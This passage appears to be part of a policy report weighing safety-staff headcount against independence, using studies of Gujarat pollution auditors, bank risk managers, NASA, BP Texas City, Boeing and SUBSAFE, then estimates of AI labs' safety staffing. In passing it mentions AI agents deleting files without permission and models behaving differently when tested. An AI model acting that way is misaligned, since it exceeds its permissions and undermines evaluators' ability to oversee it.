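SENIC measured the hospitals' own staff, but the bank and workplace studies measured government staff. A bank supervisor can restrict a bank's growth or start a process that ends in a fine, and the bank can't cut the supervisor's budget. A lab's risk team may have neither advantage. Doubling that team could therefore achieve much less than doubling the hours of bank supervisors, at least if the extra staff can only advise. (Studies that vary independence while holding the number of staff fixed are a separate matter.)

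Inside staff see the work every day, while an OSHA inspector might visit once in several years. Inside staff can also fix problems as they find them, the way infection-control nurses do when they train ward staff.

Hirtle and colleagues suggest that close supervision may work partly by giving a bank's own risk managers more influence over its decisions, though their data can't test this. If they are right, a safety function of a given size would achieve more at a lab with a demanding regulator, and some of the benefit found in the bank studies came from risk staff, whom the studies didn't count.

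The inspection studies also don't measure whether firms behave better because an inspector might come. A lab's internal safety team probably has less of this effect, since colleagues already know when and how it will test their work.

### Rare catastrophes

All of these methods require a large number of harmful events. American hospitals had about 2 million infections a year in the mid-1970s, and 26% of thrifts outside the Dallas district failed during the period that Kandrac and Schlusche studied. Large banks fail so rarely that Hirtle and colleagues had to use bad loans and volatile earnings instead of failures. In Eisenbach and colleagues' data, only one of the top-ranked banks failed.

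The problem is much worse for AI labs. Suppose that doubling a lab's safety function would halve its yearly chance of causing a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. A researcher would need about 4,700 lab-years of data at each staffing level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Collecting both sets of data from ten labs would take more than 900 years.

Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as AI agents that delete files without permission. These happen often enough to study, and a lab could randomly vary the amount of checking across projects. But the result would apply to disasters only if the same checks prevent both.

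A single disaster wouldn't be enough to show whether oversight was at fault. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, describes a model in which a bank can fail through bad luck even when it was prudent and its supervisors did everything right. In that model, it's "nearly impossible to draw inference from an individual event" if all one knows is that it ended badly. Judging the oversight requires finding out what the overseers knew, what they recommended and what happened next.

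## Studies of independence and reporting lines

Someone who checks another person's work may keep quiet about a problem they find, especially if the other person pays them or can end their career. Several researchers have studied what changes when overseers answer to somebody else. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in India, and most of the rest comes from banks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

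Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

As safeguards, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

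Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a reformed system and left the others as a control group. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
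2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

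Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at control factories, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found 59% over the limit. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings at control factories and about 5% at reformed ones, a fall of roughly 80%. These figures imply that auditors reported about 35 of every 100 over-limit readings the engineers found in the control group, and about 86 of every 100 in the reformed group.

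Some false reporting continued after the reform. At factories covered by the reform, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the control factories. Almost all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the drop in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few control factories with extreme readings account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

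The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reporting seems to have changed factories' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on the report.

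### What the trial can and can't separate

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making auditors independent of the factory, and how much from repeating their readings and paying them for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the higher fee, repeat readings and random assignment depended on one another. If only the fee had gone up, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the factory. With repeat readings but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have helped an auditor get hired again. And if the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, a randomly assigned auditor would have lost money by doing the job properly.

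Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed factories had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The start date wasn't random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The threat of a check also seems to matter by itself, because auditors at control factories reported more accurately if engineers had recently repeated the readings at one of the auditors' clients.

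The trial rules out the explanation that the reformed factories got better auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both groups. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed factory than at a control factory. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to report what they found.

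### Risk managers inside a bank

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, a lab's safety staff have the same employer as the people they check. The best evidence on independence inside a firm comes from the mortgage department of a large European bank. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. It paid its risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) used 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank to estimate how much review by a risk manager reduced defaults. For each application, the bank's software calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but a risk manager made the final decision on those past a certain threshold.

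Risk managers reviewed the riskier applications, so comparing reviewed loans with the rest would be misleading. Berg instead compared loans on either side of the threshold for review. From May 2009, a loan of 90% to 100% of the home's value needed a review if the borrower's rating was 6 but not if it was 5.

| Default rate within two years | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 (no review for either) | 9.4% | 14.2% |
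| From May 2009 (review for rating 6 only) | 4.4% | 2.5% |

In a 2014 draft, Berg estimated that review cut the odds of default by about 66% at this threshold. A separate method, which compared loans affected by the rule change with unaffected loans, gave an estimate of almost 60%.

Loan officers could try to avoid a review by changing an application's details until it fell on the side of the threshold that didn't require one. When Berg instead used their original entries, which the bank's system had stored, the estimated effect of review fell from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9 and was significant only at the 10% level.

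Berg stresses in slides from the same year that the risk managers had the same information as the loan officers but different incentives. The risk managers never met the customers. Review also helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones, so it probably wasn't just making up for a lack of experience. But the study can't separate the effect of the reviewer's independence from the effects of having a second reader and giving that reader a veto. A second loan officer, also paid by volume, might have caught some of the same mistakes.

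Risk managers approved about 80% of the loans they reviewed. Suppose 5% of these loans would have defaulted without review, and rejections alone cut the rate to 2.5%. The rejected fifth would then need a default rate of 15%, six times that of the approved loans. Either the risk managers were very good at picking out bad loans from the paperwork, or loan officers submitted better applications because they knew someone would check.

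Berg compares risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate rarely stopped a candidacy, but everyone else had to prepare for the objections.

### The rank, pay and reporting line of risk officers

Other researchers have compared whole banks. This evidence is weaker, because banks decide for themselves how much power to give a risk officer.

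Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a risk management index for the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (firms that own banks). They took five facts from company filings:

- whether the chief risk officer was an executive officer
- whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's
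- whether any outside director on the board's risk committee had banking experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the five using principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. The index doesn't count risk staff. It also leaves out whether the managers' own risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive, because the filings often omitted this information. An alternative version of the index includes it.

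When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. Tail risk here is the average loss on the bank's shares during the stock market's worst 5% of days. Banks with a high index in 2006 also held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities during the financial crisis and had a smaller share of bad loans. The 2012 version of the paper covers 1995 to 2010 and again finds that banks with a higher index had lower tail risk, as well as higher returns on assets.

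The main doubt is whether the risk officer caused any of this. A cautious chief executive might both take fewer risks and promote the risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This rules out permanent differences in culture as an explanation, but not the arrival of a new chief executive. They also used data from at least three years earlier to predict the index, but this works only if the older data have no other connection to current risk.

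The pay figures are partly estimates too. Companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in 19.5% of cases. For the rest, the researchers used the finance chief's pay or a figure just below the fifth-highest salary.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the 2007–08 crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The banks had chosen these reporting lines, so the difference may instead reflect how much attention their boards paid to risk. The study also measured performance by shareholders' returns and profitability, not safety.

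Ellul and Yerramilli report that Keys and colleagues (2009) found lower default rates at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay. Higher pay may give a risk manager more influence, but it may also attract a better one, and a lender that wants to avoid bad loans has reason to want both.

Appointing a risk officer isn't necessarily enough. Da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2019) found that listed US insurers with a chief risk officer had lower market values between 2009 and 2017. Values were higher where the officer sat on the board's pay committee or was partly paid in shares. Market value is a poor measure of safety, however. A risk officer who owns shares profits when risky bets succeed, so an arrangement that investors like could make the officer less independent.

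### Internal audit and compliance

Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared how two teams at a credit rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that worked closer to the business. The more the two teams disagreed about a security, the more likely the agency was to downgrade it later. The surveillance team may have had newer information, so its independence doesn't necessarily explain its accuracy.

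Ege (2015) found that management misconduct was less likely at companies with higher-quality internal audit departments, and that auditors' competence on its own was also associated with less misconduct. These links may not be causal, since well-run companies probably have both good auditors and honest managers. Still, the study suggests that a board shouldn't settle for an audit team that reports to the right people but can't understand what it is auditing.

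There seems to be less evidence on whether compliance officers get better results when they report to the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) or to the chief executive. The usual objection to the general counsel is that a company's lawyer has to defend it, while a compliance officer has to look for what it did wrong. Reporting to the chief executive avoids that conflict, but a chief executive who wants to launch a product on time has a conflict too. The Gujarat trial suggests that, under either arrangement, it matters who can replace the compliance officer or cut their pay after an unwelcome report.

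### The case against separation

Staff who are separate from the people they check still depend on them for information, and checking can make that information worse. In another study that Berg cites, Brown and colleagues (2013) found that loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating their subjective assessments of borrowers. At the bank Berg studied, a risk manager could use such an assessment only as far as they trusted the loan officer. The bank always paired each loan officer with the same risk manager, which gave the two a chance to build that trust.

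A mortgage file also contains most of what a reviewer needs, such as the borrower's income and an appraisal of the house. An AI lab's evaluators might lose more information by being separate from its researchers. A researcher who vaguely senses that a model behaves differently when it is being tested may mention it over lunch but never put it in a report.

But people who stay close to the work have their own reasons to hold back information. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) found that loan officers held back less when they were rotated between borrowers. An officer who has handled a borrower for years is reluctant to report bad news because it reflects badly on their earlier judgment. A safety researcher who helped design a model's training could be reluctant to report problems with the model for the same reason.

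Separation can also leave reviewers knowing less about the work they review. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a complicated client's books, so it may be better to assign one for several years than to change every year. They didn't measure this loss of knowledge, and it was probably small in Gujarat, where auditors took standard measurements. It would be larger for someone who has to understand how a lab trained a new kind of model.

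Operating staff may take less care when someone else is responsible for catching their mistakes. In experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), people put in less effort when they felt controlled. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* also raises the possibility that some banks took more risk after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required more formal risk oversight, because the new oversight made their managers more confident. At Berg's bank, any loss of effort was smaller than the benefit of review, since defaults still fell by half or more.

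Finally, a separate team may have less influence because its members aren't present when colleagues make decisions. Ellul (2015) reviews research on banks in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* and concludes that a strong risk function can limit tail risk if it fits the bank's business model and culture. The risk managers in Berg's study could reject a loan, so they didn't need to persuade anyone. If a lab separated its safety staff without giving them authority to stop work, it would take on the disadvantages of separation, and the staff would still have to persuade their colleagues.

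### Whether independence replaces size

Hiring more auditors would have done little for Gujarat under the old rules, because a second auditor chosen and paid by the same factory would probably have filed another false report. But the reform also took more money. It raised the average fee by almost 90%, and the repeat readings cost extra. An independent auditor couldn't have afforded the tests on the old fee. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements would have spent about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly, while the fee rose by only about 21,000.

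A simple model shows how the two interact. Let d be the chance that safety staff detect a dangerous problem, h the chance that they report it honestly, and a the chance that the firm acts on the report. The chance that the firm deals with the problem is then

d × h × a

Adding staff mainly raises d, independence mainly raises h, and stop authority raises a. In this example, d and a both start at 50%. Suppose doubling the staff raises d to 75%, because the new staff find half of what the others miss. For h, the example uses the two rough reporting rates from Gujarat, 35% and 86%.

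| Change | d | h | a | Chance that the firm deals with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 50% | 9% |
| Twice the staff | 75% | 35% | 50% | 13% |
| Independence | 50% | 86% | 50% | 22% |
| Both | 75% | 86% | 50% | 32% |

Independence helps more here because honest reporting is initially the least likely step. Once h, the probability of honest reporting, is 86%, full independence could raise the overall chance by at most another sixth, while doubling the staff would raise it by half. A lab whose safety staff already report honestly has more to gain from hiring or stop authority than from further independence.

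In this model, if independence raises h from 35% to 86%, separation does more harm than good only if the loss of information and expertise cuts d from 50% to below about 20%. If h starts at 80% instead, a fall in d to 46% is enough to cancel the benefit.

The bank studies don't show how large an independent team needs to be. Risk managers at the bank Berg studied reviewed only 11% of applications, which suggests that a fairly small team can achieve a lot if it gets the right cases. Ellul and Yerramilli's index doesn't measure headcount. Banks with powerful risk officers may also have had more risk staff, so some of the apparent benefit of status could be due to team size. None of these studies varied staffing and independence separately.

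To find out whether its evaluators need more independence, an AI lab could have people outside the research department rerun a random fifth of the evaluations, as the engineers did with the auditors' readings. The invented lab has 60 evaluators, so if a rerun takes as much work as the original, this would need about 12 more people, or 0.24% of its staff.

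## What accident investigations found about safety departments

After a disaster, official investigators can read emails and question staff to find out whether the safety department missed the danger, kept quiet about it, or raised it without effect. Statistical studies rarely provide this detail.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, 17 years apart, and investigators found much the same faults in its safety organisation both times. Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986, when hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference the evening before the launch.

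NASA's chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, together about a third of a full-time job. The space centres had many more safety staff, but those at Kennedy and Marshall reported to the people whose work they checked. Marshall's safety workforce also shrank as the number of flights rose. The commission recommended a new headquarters office with direct authority over safety, independence from other programmes and enough staff for the job, but didn't specify a number.

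NASA created a safety office in 1986 but gave its head no direct authority, and safety staff at the centres still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors objected to this in 1990. A review team in 1999 and a task force in 2002 also found that NASA's safety organisation wasn't independent enough.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the safety staff in the key meetings were "largely silent".

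The board blamed this silence on a lack of independent funding and expertise. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres, so it decided how much checking it received and paid the people who did it. Those people couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either accept the engineers' conclusions or argue with colleagues who almost always knew more. One official held four roles across Johnson Space Center, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of their own activities before each launch.

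The shuttle programme employed about 17,500 people in 2002, and its manager had a safety staff of one. Other safety staff worked at the centres and at the main contractor, but the board still thought the whole safety organisation was chronically understaffed.

The 2002 task force concluded that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission, even though safety staff had formal authority to stop a launch. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation, and the headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness. The task force proposed giving safety staff one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

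The board went further and recommended an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and only it could waive technical requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

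NASA accepted all the board's recommendations. It set up an independent engineering and safety centre in 2003 and later gave its engineers and safety staff a separate chain of command for technical decisions. An essay on SpaceRef, a space news site, argues that accepting them all may have been a mistake, because NASA hadn't first compared the recommendations with the other risks it was tracking.

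The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that Kennedy had cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%, and that Marshall had cut its own from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Kennedy's managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting contractors' work, and they recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections. As with Gujarat's auditors, the number of checks was a poor guide to how many faults were reported. The board considered these problems unrelated to the loss of Columbia but thought they could contribute to a future accident.

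Workplace safety, by contrast, was strong. Workers carried cards that let them call a "time out", and a common remark in interviews was "If anything, we go overboard on safety."

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that most of the victims had no need to be nearby. The refinery's rules required managers to confirm before a startup that all non-essential people had left, but nobody carried out any step of that check.

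At BP's Texas City refinery, a manager and four coordinators were responsible for process safety, which means preventing explosions, fires and chemical releases. They made up about 0.3% of the refinery's roughly 1,800 BP employees. The group led every hazard study and oversaw safety reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes each year, or 300 to 400 per person.

The group's manager evidently understood the danger. In 2004, the manager and two other BP engineers published the lessons of three accidents at a BP refinery in Scotland. They wrote that preventing major accidents requires a specific focus on process safety, beyond ordinary safety management, and that counting days off work is a poor way to measure process safety.

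BP had weakened the reporting line of its process safety staff several years before the Texas City refinery accident. The refinery had belonged to Amoco, which had a central process safety group under a senior vice president. After the two companies merged, BP split up the group and spread its work across the business. This saved money, but process safety staff no longer reported to senior refining executives. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, concluded that the change had left BP with "a number of weak process safety voices".

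In 1999 BP also told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but the Texas City refinery came close to the target. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in one year.

Half of the staff bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by an injury rate that doesn't count deaths. In 2004, staff recorded 48,000 observations of how safely people were working, and three people died in major accidents at the refinery. That year's report to the chief executive described real advances in safety but did not mention the deaths.

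The Texas City refinery did a lot of safety work, but mostly on slips and falls. Counting everyone with "safety" in their job title would not have revealed the problem. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it assigned most of its safety staff to preventing offensive answers and few to testing whether its models can help someone make a pathogen.

The Baker panel recommended better process safety audits and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. BP said it would adopt the recommendations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) urged the government to make refineries and chemical plants assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts.

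Three years later, BP's *Deepwater Horizon* well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP evidently hadn't fixed the problem across the company, though this doesn't show that the panel's advice was wrong, because the panel had looked only at refineries. In late 2010, BP set up a central safety and operational risk function that reported to the chief executive, placed its own experts in the operating units, and could intervene in any of BP's technical work. The new function was closer to Amoco's old structure than to the one that replaced it, but had more power. BP hasn't had another disaster on that scale, but such disasters are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the new function works.

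### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. These employees check designs on the government's behalf while Boeing pays them. When two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, about 1,500 employees were doing this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, roughly one overseer for every 33 employees.

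In 2020, the House transportation committee published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the certification staff who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Counting all 1,500 certification staff would make Boeing's safety share look generous despite these problems.

After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024). The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* reports that Boeing had reorganised the certification unit, which left managers fewer ways to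 interfere with its staff or punish them. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

Boeing's main safety management staff report to a chief aerospace safety officer in the company's engineering function, outside the business that builds airliners, but some of the certification staff work inside that business. The FAA accepts all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

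Boeing had also been reducing inspections on its production lines. In 2019 the machinists' union said the company planned to cut as many as 900 quality inspectors over two years. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without its four bolts.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that the bolts were missing because Boeing had failed to give factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow its rules for removing parts. Nobody had recorded that the plug had been opened, so nobody inspected it afterwards. More inspectors probably wouldn't have helped unless one of them had happened to look at it. The board also blamed the FAA, whose checks and audits had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

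The expert panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, so its findings about retaliation don't explain the door plug accident. After that accident, the FAA limited 737 production to 38 a month until October 2025. The FAA didn't need Boeing's agreement to do this, so it had stronger stop authority than the certification staff.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next morning. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, pointed out that the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

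The vacancy probably wasn't the main cause. The bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, while it still had a risk officer. The review also found that when the bank's model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions and kept the investments. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. A bank run this way might have ignored a new risk officer too. The long vacancy may have been more a sign of how little the bank's leaders valued the job than a cause of its problems. The statistical studies of risk officers also have difficulty telling these apart.

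Government supervisors had noticed many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. It also noted that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

### SUBSAFE

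The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the usual example of an arrangement that works. It began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. It is meant to ensure that a submarine's hull keeps the water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. At the start, the Navy restricted each submarine's diving depth and manoeuvres until the programme had recertified it, which let safety staff reduce the risk without keeping the whole fleet in port.

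The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority owns the safety requirements, and a third organisation verifies that each submarine meets them. The manager can't relax a requirement unless the other two agree. The board also found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the requirements and the waivers.

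Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification and sank in 1968 with 99 people on board.

This comparison probably overstates what SUBSAFE achieved, because most of the early losses involved much older kinds of submarine. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost only three submarines, in 1949, 1958 and 1963. Counting the Scorpion, it has lost four in the 81 years since the war, three of them in the first 18. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of at least three of the four losses falling in those 18 years would be about 4%.

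Even this comparison is slightly biased against the earlier period, because the Navy started the programme in response to the loss of the Thresher. If the Thresher is excluded, two of the three remaining losses came in the first 18 years. The chance of at least two falling in that period would be about 13% if the rate of loss had stayed constant. The record fits the view that SUBSAFE works, but other improvements in submarines over the same decades could explain part of the fall in losses.

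### Selection and hindsight

Investigators visit organisations that have had a disaster but rarely visit similar ones that haven't, so they can't tell how common the faults they find are elsewhere.

Accident reports can show how many of the firms that had disasters had safety staff who depended on the people they checked, but not how many other firms did. We need both figures to tell whether dependence is linked to disasters. Suppose nine in ten firms that had a disaster had dependent safety staff. If only half of all other firms did, a firm with dependent staff would have about nine times the odds of a disaster as a firm with independent staff. If nine in ten of the other firms did, the odds would be the same for both.

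NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money throughout the 87 successful flights between Challenger and Columbia. The Baker panel found serious process safety deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one of them had had a major explosion. These faults may well have raised the risk, but most of the time they didn't lead to a disaster.

The Columbia board looked at organisations with good records: SUBSAFE, the Navy's reactor programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. The corporation reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and it didn't check whether others with the same structure had failed. The Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets than commercial customers did.

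Accident investigations are also prone to hindsight bias. Once a joint has failed, the earlier warnings about it stand out from hundreds of others that came to nothing. The Challenger commission wrote that the trend in damage to the joint's seals was easy to recognise "in retrospect", and Marshall's head of quality said that the data "just jumps off the page at you". The Columbia board heard from an expert on hindsight bias, but hearing about the bias doesn't remove it.

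Findings recorded before an accident are more convincing because hindsight can't have shaped them. The 2002 task force on the shuttle, for example, reported before Columbia was lost. In 2001, managers at Texas City warned that a worker would die within three or four years unless the site improved a great deal. They were right about the danger but blamed unsafe acts by workers for 90% of injuries, so they recommended more of the behavioural programme that did little for process safety. Some earlier assessments were reassuring. In 1996, NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that handing shuttle operations to a contractor hadn't created unacceptable risks.

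Some investigators also had a stake in the outcome, or knew one another's work. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board acknowledged that BP had formed and paid for the Baker panel, but called the panel's work independent. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank was partly a review of itself. Two members of the Baker panel, Nancy Leveson and Douglas Wiegmann, had earlier advised the Columbia board. A third, Skip Bowman, had run the Navy's reactor programme, which the Columbia board held up as a model.

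Diane Vaughan, a sociologist known for a book on Challenger, largely wrote the Columbia report's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. When several inquiries agree, it may be partly because the same few experts shaped what they looked for, though Vaughan's involvement doesn't make the comparison wrong.

### Findings that recur

Several findings appear in more than one inquiry, and somebody had reported most of them before the accident.

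| Finding | Cases | Reported beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Managers controlled the money, pay or posts of people who checked their work | Challenger, Columbia, Boeing | Columbia, in 1990 |
| Cuts weakened safety work | Challenger, Columbia, Texas City | Columbia, in 1999; Texas City, in 2002 |
| Workplace safety was strong while safety against disasters was weak | Columbia, Texas City | Texas City, in 2002 |
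| Safety staff lacked independent power to stop the work | Columbia | Columbia, in 2002 |

The first finding is the most reliable, because the Gujarat trial also supports it. The finding about cuts is weaker, because many companies cut costs without having an accident, and a safety department that loses staff may have had more than it needed.

The inquiries also suggest that organizations often detect a danger but fail to act on it. At Texas City and Silicon Valley Bank, people had told management about serious problems years or months earlier. More safety staff would have helped there only if they had made managers more likely to act. The door plug is the clearest exception, since nobody who might have stopped the aircraft from leaving the factory knew that the bolts were missing. Incidents at AI labs may involve either kind of failure.

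Investigators thought NASA had too few safety staff before both shuttle accidents, and at Texas City five people had a great deal to review. But neither NASA inquiry recommended a number or ratio. Their main recommendations concerned who should pay the safety staff, whom they should report to, and who should have the final say on technical requirements.

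## How much frontier AI developers spend on safety

Nobody outside the AI labs can demand their records and count their safety staff, as investigators can at a refinery after an explosion. The figures for labs therefore come from a columnist's estimate, one company's disclosure about itself, anonymous sources and counts of published papers. The measured shares of staff and compute devoted to safety mostly run from about 1% to 6%, but they are shares of different totals.

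### Headcount

Olson's rough estimate from March 2026 is that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety. These figures come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of Olson's column.

About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees when Fortune profiled its chief executive and around 3,000 by May 2026 (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*, 2026). Even if all 170 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about 6% to 7% of its staff.

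Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. At the invented lab, safety researchers are 3% of all staff and the whole safety function is 11.6%, so the choice of definition could easily change the answer by a factor of about four. Olson's count is probably closer to a count of researchers, since xAI presumably employs more than three people to secure its systems, enforce its usage rules and deal with regulators.

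An earlier count at OpenAI shows how much definitions matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Olson's count 19 months later was about twelve times as high, probably mostly because the two counted different groups of people.

The lab's own staff may not recognise an outsider's categories either. When the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety (preventing human extinction or something comparably bad), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. A new count would be even harder because OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

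Labs sometimes publish figures about their safety teams that don't show what share of the lab those teams make up. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That made the team about 90% larger than at the start of 2023, but the percentages don't show how many people it had, and the rest of Google DeepMind may also have grown.

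Outsiders can estimate a team's size by judging how many full-time people its research agenda and papers would require. This method misses people who work on safety only some of the time. It also misses anyone whose work the lab doesn't publish, which probably includes most safeguards and security staff.

### Anthropic's share of compute

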